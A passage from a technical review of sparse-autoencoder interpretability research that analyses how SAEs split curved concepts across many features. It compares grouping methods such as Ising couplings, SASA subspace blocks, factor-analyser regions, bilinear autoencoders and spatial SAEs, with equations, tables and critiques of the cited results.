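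A feature label such as "cold weather" can be accurate but still mislead by leaving out the rest of the temperature curve. Absorption can also make a label misleading, by leaving the feature with one that is too broad. A useful experiment would be to label whole groups of features and test whether those labels predict activity on new text better than labels for single features do, with random groups of the same size as a control.

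The paper claims only that manifolds can partly explain many of these problems, and it doesn't test this explanation against alternatives.

### Whether manifolds use up an SAE's features

If SAEs cover curves with many features, making an SAE wider may add more features to familiar concepts instead of finding new ones. Michaud and colleagues modelled this possibility before the Llama study. They treat training as a choice of how to divide $N$ features among concepts. If concept $i$ appears with frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ features, the total loss is

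$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

This assumes that each feature serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. A discrete concept needs only one feature, but adding features to a manifold can keep reducing the loss slightly because each feature covers a narrower patch.

Suppose the loss on each concept falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the best allocation, one more feature reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it goes, which gives $n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts learned grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

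$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

A single common manifold can be enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated one manifold alongside many discrete concepts, with $\alpha=0.5$, and an SAE with 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts. We can reproduce this figure with $\beta=0.05$. The gain from adding the $n$-th feature to the manifold is then proportional to $0.05\,n^{-1.05}$, and the gain from learning the $D$-th concept to $D^{-1.5}$. With nearly all the features on the manifold, the two gains are equal when $D$ is about 2.9 million.

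Whether this happens in practice depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which are both uncertain. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. We used that value and their rough estimates of $\alpha$ to calculate how many more concepts an SAE would learn with ten times as many features. The next table shows the results.

| Basis for the estimate | $\alpha$ | Growth in concepts learned |
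|---|---|---|
| Scaling of language models, low estimate | 0.07 | 9.6 times |
| Scaling of language models, high estimate | 0.34 | 6.1 times |
| Firing rates of SAE features, low estimate | 0.5 | 5.0 times |
| Firing rates of SAE features, high estimate | 0.7 | 4.1 times |

The estimates from firing rates appear to contain a mistake. Michaud and colleagues sorted the features of two Gemma SAEs by how often they fire and found that frequency fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. But in their model the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be −0.43 and −0.26. The model doesn't cover negative values of $\alpha$, so these estimates can't be used to determine which regime applies. If anything, such a slow decline in frequency makes it more worthwhile for an SAE to learn new concepts.

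Michaud and colleagues say the strongest other evidence against the harmful regime is probably their earlier result that SAEs stop tiling artificial concepts when the concepts also vary in strength.

They also looked for crowded features in real SAEs. Few features in SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b had a close neighbour in decoder direction. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one they investigated, the neighbour in each of these pairs did not fire once in over 250 million tokens. An SAE for the vision model Inception-v1 had many more close neighbours, though these could be duplicates.

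This is evidence against extreme crowding, but not against the milder dilution that the Llama study describes. When twelve directions are evenly spaced on a flat circle, neighbours have a cosine of only 0.87, and the cosine doesn't exceed 0.97 until there are 26 directions. An SAE could therefore represent a circle with several times more features than necessary without producing the near-duplicates that Michaud and colleagues looked for.

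Later work has examined how the shape of the activations affects reconstruction across a model's layers. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, analysed 844 existing SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they measured how quickly the reconstruction error fell as the SAEs became wider. They then fitted a model to predict this rate from four properties of the layer's activations, including their intrinsic dimension and curvature. In layers left out of the fit, including blocks of neighbouring layers, these properties predicted the rate better than depth alone did.

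An experiment that trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds separated the effects of dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how quickly error fell as SAE width increased, while curvature determined how much error remained at the largest width. This agrees with the idea that SAEs struggle with curved data.

The evidence from Gemma is less direct than that from the artificial experiment. Only two widths were available at every layer, so the estimated rate at most layers comes from comparing just those two. The measurements also describe all of a layer's activations together rather than the curve for one concept, so they don't show whether SAEs use too many features on years or colours.

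### How active features change with context

Groups of features are easier to interpret if the same features fire whenever a concept appears. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether this happens by comparing the sets of features that different words activate. Their main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, and they found broadly similar patterns in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

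In one study, researchers took categories, such as birds, from classic psychology experiments. They measured the similarity of two words by the Jaccard similarity of their active SAE features, then grouped the words into clusters. These clusters matched the human categories no better than clusters based on the cosine similarity of the model's ordinary activation vectors. The SAE features also failed to reflect people's judgments of how typical each member is of its category, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin.

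The features may still be meaningful despite this result. If robins and penguins activate different features from the same group, Jaccard similarity treats those features as unrelated. Counting shared groups instead of shared features would test the manifold account more fairly. If the groups are real, this should improve similarity more than using random groups of the same sizes would.

In a second experiment, they added adjectives to a noun, for example changing "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel". If each feature stood for a separate property, adding "yellow" should activate new features and leave the features for "shovel" active. Across 200 series of prompts with up to five adjectives, typically 20–60% of the noun's original features switched off. Adding more adjectives generally switched off more of them.

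Some losses are legitimate, since a feature that detects a noun directly after "a" should switch off when an adjective comes between them. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of features active, so it would also have to drop some to make room for new ones, but the losses occurred in designs without this limit. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it, showed similar trends. Bolik and colleagues didn't test BatchTopK SAEs, the type that Bhalla and colleagues used to search for groups.

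Many of the lost features were still detectable elsewhere in the model. In the middle layers, about 60% of them had been active at an earlier layer. Bolik and colleagues found that, on the noun itself, about 80% of these features had pre-activations close to zero and only a few had strongly negative ones.

A small change in context can push a feature below its threshold even if the model still represents the concept in much the same way, so couplings from an Ising model fitted to on/off codes on one kind of text may not hold on another. An analyst could repeat the adjective experiment with a recovered group and measure whether the activation's position in the group's span changes less than the list of active features does.

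### Follow-up work on other models

As of October 2026, no other team appears to have published a direct replication of the Llama search. The closest extension is Xu's work, which applies the method to a different part of the model, the attention heads.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) offers another explanation for fragmented features, based on vision models. Ordinary SAEs process each image patch separately, as if neighbouring patches were independent, so a feature for grass may fire on only part of a lawn. The study reports that an SAE trained without this assumption recovered known concepts in artificial data more reliably, and that its features matched concepts better in the vision model DINOv2.

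This kind of fragmentation divides one object across positions in an image, unlike dilution, which divides a range of values among features. But language-model SAEs also process each token separately, so ignoring context could make their features less consistent even when the underlying concept isn't curved.

Simple correlations have also produced meaningful groups of features in a self-driving model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) treated each SAE feature as on or off, linked pairs with a correlation above 0.35 and kept connected groups of at least three features. This gave four groups of 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. A second clustering method, which needed no threshold, put 94.3% of the features in the same groups.

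The researchers assigned each driving scene to its most active group and matched each group to the route it most often represented. Two groups corresponded to driving straight, one to left turns and one to right turns. This matching gave the correct intended route for 98.3% of scenes overall, but for 92.9% of left turns and 86.4% of right turns. We calculate from these figures that roughly 80–90% of the scenes involved driving straight, so always guessing "straight" would also have scored well.

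The method found broad categories without an Ising model. But keeping only correlations above a positive threshold could miss a continuous concept that connects those categories, such as a curve running from left through straight to right.

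## Training the autoencoder to learn groups directly

Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping features after training as "a workaround, not a solution". An ordinary SAE's loss depends only on reconstruction and sparsity, so nothing in training keeps the features of one concept together. An Ising fit can therefore recover only the grouping that the features happen to preserve. The alternative is to train a model whose units are already groups, and recent designs differ mainly in what counts as a group.

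### Groups as subspaces

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) introduces SASA, an SAE whose features are divided into blocks of a fixed size $r$. Block $b$ turns an activation $x$ into $r$ numbers, $p_b = E_b x$. The model keeps the $s$ blocks with the largest $\|p_b\|$ and adds up their contributions $D_b p_b$. The numbers in a block can be negative, so a block of two features can represent every point on a circle centred on the origin, whereas an ordinary SAE needs three features to do so.

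Training minimises

$$\sum_x \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_b \|D_bE_b\|_* .$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which here measure how strongly the block uses each of its dimensions. Penalising it shrinks the dimensions a block doesn't need, so a six-dimensional block can use just two dimensions to represent a circle.

Their argument against single directions starts from a lower bound. Suppose a concept fills a sphere of radius $t$ in a $k$-dimensional space, and at most $q$ directions may be active at once, with $q$ smaller than $k$. Reaching every point to within an error $\varepsilon$ then takes at least

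$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(k-q)/q}$$

directions, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. Once $q$ reaches $k$, the bound no longer applies and $k$ directions are enough. The theorem allows negative weights. For a circle of radius 1 and an error of 0.1, we calculate the exact numbers with and without them:

| Directions active at once | Weights of either sign | Non-negative weights |
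|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 32 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |

The bound therefore matters only if training leaves fewer active features than the concept has dimensions. The bound also assumes that the concept covers a whole patch of the sphere. A helix spans three dimensions but is only a curve, so halving the error roughly doubles the number of single directions required. The formula for a full sphere would quadruple that number.

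Dalili and Mahdavi argue that training does push SAEs towards one active direction at a time. They prove that, under an L1 penalty, a set of $k$ perpendicular directions is not a minimum of the loss, because turning a spare feature to point between them lowers the loss by reducing total activation, as described earlier for SAEs that tile a circle. But this saving shrinks quickly as directions are added. With twelve evenly spaced directions, the worst point on a circle of radius 1 needs a total activation of 1.035, compared with the minimum of 1, so a finer tiling gains almost nothing.

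They present the proof as an explanation for the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues observed. The proof can explain only part of that dilution, since TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no L1 penalty. They also measured much less redundancy than the theory might suggest. They clustered the decoder directions of existing SAEs and compared each cluster's size with the number of dimensions that hold 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 2.18 in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral 7B.

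They prove the opposite for SASA. Every optimal solution puts a whole concept in one block if the concept appears alone, only one block is active, the block is large enough and $\lambda$ is small enough. The proof extends to several concepts at once only if their subspaces are nearly perpendicular. With ten active blocks, as in their experiments, no direction in one subspace may have a cosine above 0.053 with any direction in another. Their autoencoder for GPT-2 has 2,048 blocks of six directions each in a 768-dimensional space. If every block spans six dimensions, we calculate that at least two blocks must contain directions with a cosine of at least 0.086 between them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may still find the right blocks, though the theory doesn't guarantee it.

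### How well the subspace model works

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small and layer 8 of Mistral 7B, and compared it with SAEs that other researchers had trained on twice as much text. Absorption here is the average share of a first-letter concept, such as "starts with S", that other features represent when the main feature fails to fire.

| | GPT-2, standard | GPT-2, SASA | Mistral, standard | SASA, Mistral |
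|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 million | 150 million | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Variance explained | 99.1% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| Active numbers per token | 60 | 60 | 285 | 80 |
| Absorption | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.0% | 18.3% |

The older SAEs differ from SASA in more than their units, so a second comparison is fairer. It used GPT-2 and gave SASA and a TopK SAE the same data and training schedule. SASA had less absorption (4.6%, against 11.4% for TopK) but left more of the variance unexplained (1.1%, against 0.7%). Its reconstruction error was therefore about 1.6 times as large, though both errors are small. The two scored almost the same on how well automatic labels fit.

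The theoretical claim that SASA needs less text is weaker than these results. For a circle in GPT-2's activation space, the theorem guarantees success at 10% error with about 530,000 samples, at 95% confidence. The matching calculation for 16 single directions shows only that one might be left untrained with fewer than about 90 samples. Both bounds could hold even if SASA had no advantage on a circle.

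One block in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons. Its six directions replace 35 directions in the clusters Engels and colleagues found for days, months and years. But six dimensions can't hold everything the model represents about time, because it took 14 dimensions to capture 90% of the variance in the raw activations for their temporal prompts.

Their evidence that the block preserves the order of the seasons is also weak. They fitted a linear map from the block's six coordinates to twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, one for each month, then used it to plot the same months. Even six random coordinates would explain about half the variation among twelve points. Fitting the map to eight months and predicting the other four would be a better test.

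The block also shows that an analyst using SASA no longer has to join scattered features, but may have to separate several concepts inside one block. Because SASA limits the number of active blocks, it benefits from storing concepts that often occur together, such as a weekday and a month, in the same block. This confuses shared context with shared meaning, a problem the Ising model was supposed to reduce. Concepts that never occur together can share a block too, since they don't compete for its coordinates on the same token. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't reveal how values are arranged within it, and they often rely on manual inspection.

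Dependence between blocks still has to be estimated from activation data. There are fewer pairs to estimate, about 2.1 million for the 2,048 blocks compared with 75 million for the 12,288 separate directions. But exactly ten blocks fire on every token, so the data can't determine the signs of the couplings, which is also a problem with TopK SAEs.

### Groups as regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, start from where activations lie instead of which directions add up to them. Their model is a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical method from the 1990s. It divides activation space into overlapping regions, each with its own centre $\mu_j$ and a few directions of variation, the columns of $W_j$. An activation from region $j$ is

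$$x = \mu_j + W_jz + \text{noise},$$

where $z$ gives the position within the region. Training adjusts the centres, the directions, the noise and the frequency of each region to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

They trained twelve such mixtures on two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million activations per mixture. The mixtures had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, each with ten directions. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", while others covered a broad theme such as film genres.

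A region represents everything about the activation at once, whereas the additive mixture of manifolds described earlier has a separate term for each concept. With seven weekdays and seven temperature levels, an additive model needs to represent 14 values, while a model with one region per combination needs 49 regions. Directions within a region can capture some of these differences, but only if the differences vary together in a nearly flat way.

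This may be why the mixture reconstructs activations poorly. Bhalla and colleagues trained one at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and report that it explained about 55% of the variance, below their 85% cut-off for SAEs. Dalili and Mahdavi found that sums of subspaces do better in raw GPT-2 activations. They divided the activations into 256 clusters, took 16 directions from each, and combined up to 16 clusters in each reconstruction. This explained 84% of the variance, compared with 74% for the best 256 directions overall. The two experiments use different models and layers, so the contrast is only suggestive.

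Despite the lower reconstruction quality, regions were useful for interventions. Shafran and colleagues tested them on tasks that involve changing one fact about an entity, such as its continent, or the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Components of the mixture did better than SAE features on all eight tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. However, the researchers trained these mixtures on the benchmark's own training data, while SAEs usually learn from general text, so some of the advantage may come from the data.

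In Gemma, removing the directions within regions and keeping only the centres left accuracy for continents at 86%, but reduced accuracy on answer positions from 80% to 39%. An analyst who looks only at which region is active would therefore miss much of the information about answer positions.

In a separate steering test, moving activations towards a region's centre had a median score roughly twice that of steering with SAE features in Gemma, and about a third higher in Llama, except at layer 8. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regions, because the SAE interventions added a fixed direction instead of moving activations towards a target. Prompting did better than both methods.

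Regions need grouping too. Shafran and colleagues asked a language model whether each of 670 regions shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour matched in 61% of cases, but all three did in only 20%. Emotions, for instance, take up several regions, including ones for happiness and surprise. To recover the whole concept, an analyst has to link neighbouring centres and decide where to stop, much as with SAE features. The advantage is that an analyst can link neighbouring regions by distance even if they are never active together, so the method doesn't need to establish whether rare events exclude each other.

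### Interactions in the weights

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, avoid activation statistics when they analyse a trained model. Each unit multiplies two linear readings of the activation:

$$f_i(x) = (l_i\cdot x)(r_i\cdot x).$$

The autoencoder reconstructs all products of pairs of entries in $x$, not $x$ itself. A 4,096-dimensional activation has 16.8 million such products, but the training loss can be calculated without listing them:

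$$f^\top Kf - 2f^\top f + \|x\|^4,\qquad K_{ij}=(l_i\cdot l_j)(r_i\cdot r_j).$$

The matrix $K$, computed directly from the weights, measures the overlap between units. Any weighted sum of units is also a quadratic function of $x$, so one can find which activations make it large without running the model on text. For example, the sum of two units that compute $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ is constant on a circle centred on the origin.

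But units can be statistically dependent without overlapping in their weights. The two units in this example use perpendicular directions, so $K_{12}=0$ even though both are needed to describe the circle. Decoder cosine has the same weakness. Dooms and Gauderis propose additions to training that encourage clustering, sparse activity and an order of importance, which could help group such units.

Products also lose the sign of the activation, since $x$ and $-x$ give the same result. On a circle of months centred on the origin, January and July would be indistinguishable. The problem needn't arise when a shape lies away from the origin. Dooms and Gauderis found two such shapes in representations of text, a circle for the first digits of years and a triangle for senses of "new". Because the model reconstructs products, its error isn't directly comparable with the variance an SAE explains.

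The method avoids the shortage of data for rare pairs, because calculating $K$ requires no coincidences. However, it measures overlap rather than which features fire together.

### Coupling neighbouring positions

The spatial SAE in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* does build a pairwise random field into training, but the pairs are positions in an image. It splits the code of patch $a$ into a smooth part $u_a$ and a local part $v_a$, which together reconstruct the activation. The main addition to the loss is

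$$\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{\text{pairs } a,b} w_{ab}\big(\|u_a-u_b\|^2-\|v_a-v_b\|^2\big),$$

where $w_{ab}$ is fixed in advance and connects nearby patches. Neighbouring patches get a lower loss if their smooth parts agree and their local parts differ. Further penalties keep both parts sparse and stop the local part from growing without limit.

Expanding the first square gives a positive coupling of $\mu w_{ab}$ between the same feature on two neighbouring patches and none between different features, which is how this model differs from the Ising model used for SAE features. It can therefore fill in patches where a grass feature is missing, but it can't link a feature for cold weather to one for hot weather.

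The gains over ordinary SAEs appeared in 288 of 300 settings on artificial data and with all four activation rules tested on DINOv2. But reconstruction was worse, mostly in fine spatial detail.

These results don't cover language models, where the same idea would need care. Neighbouring tokens often share a topic, but a feature for "Monday" should usually fire on one token and not on the words around it, so the local part of the code would have to represent most such features. More consistent firing could make it easier to fit an Ising model later, so this approach complements couplings.

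### Choosing between the two routes

The choice between estimating couplings and training a new autoencoder depends first on whether the question concerns an existing SAE. If someone already uses that SAE's features to monitor or steer a model, training a different autoencoder won't show how those features depend on one another. Estimating couplings, with the checks described earlier, is then more direct.

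Fitting couplings to an existing SAE is also faster than training a new one, though the difference is manageable. Dalili and Mahdavi report that collecting Mistral activations for a million tokens took 197 seconds, while running and updating an SAE on them took about 8 seconds. At that speed, training on 500 million tokens takes about 28 hours on their single graphics processor. Collecting the 23 million tokens needed to establish exclusion between two weekday features takes a little over an hour, not counting the fit itself.

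SASA is the strongest of these options for finding multidimensional concepts in a new model. It has been tested on two language models and loses little reconstruction quality. Its advantage over Ising groups is unproven, because Dalili and Mahdavi compared its blocks only with clusters of decoder directions. One could test this directly by training SASA and an ordinary SAE on the same activations, then measuring how well each method's groups recover the same known concepts on new text.

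| Route | When it makes sense | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Couplings fitted afterwards | the features of an existing SAE are the subject | sampling noise, hidden causes and stability |
| Subspace blocks (SASA) | multidimensional concepts are the target and retraining is possible | whether a block mixes several concepts |
| Regions (factor analysers) | locating or steering a theme matters more than full reconstruction | which neighbouring regions belong together |
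| Bilinear units | comparing units through their weights is enough | whether overlapping units also fire together |
| Spatial SAE | features break up across an image | which different features form a group |
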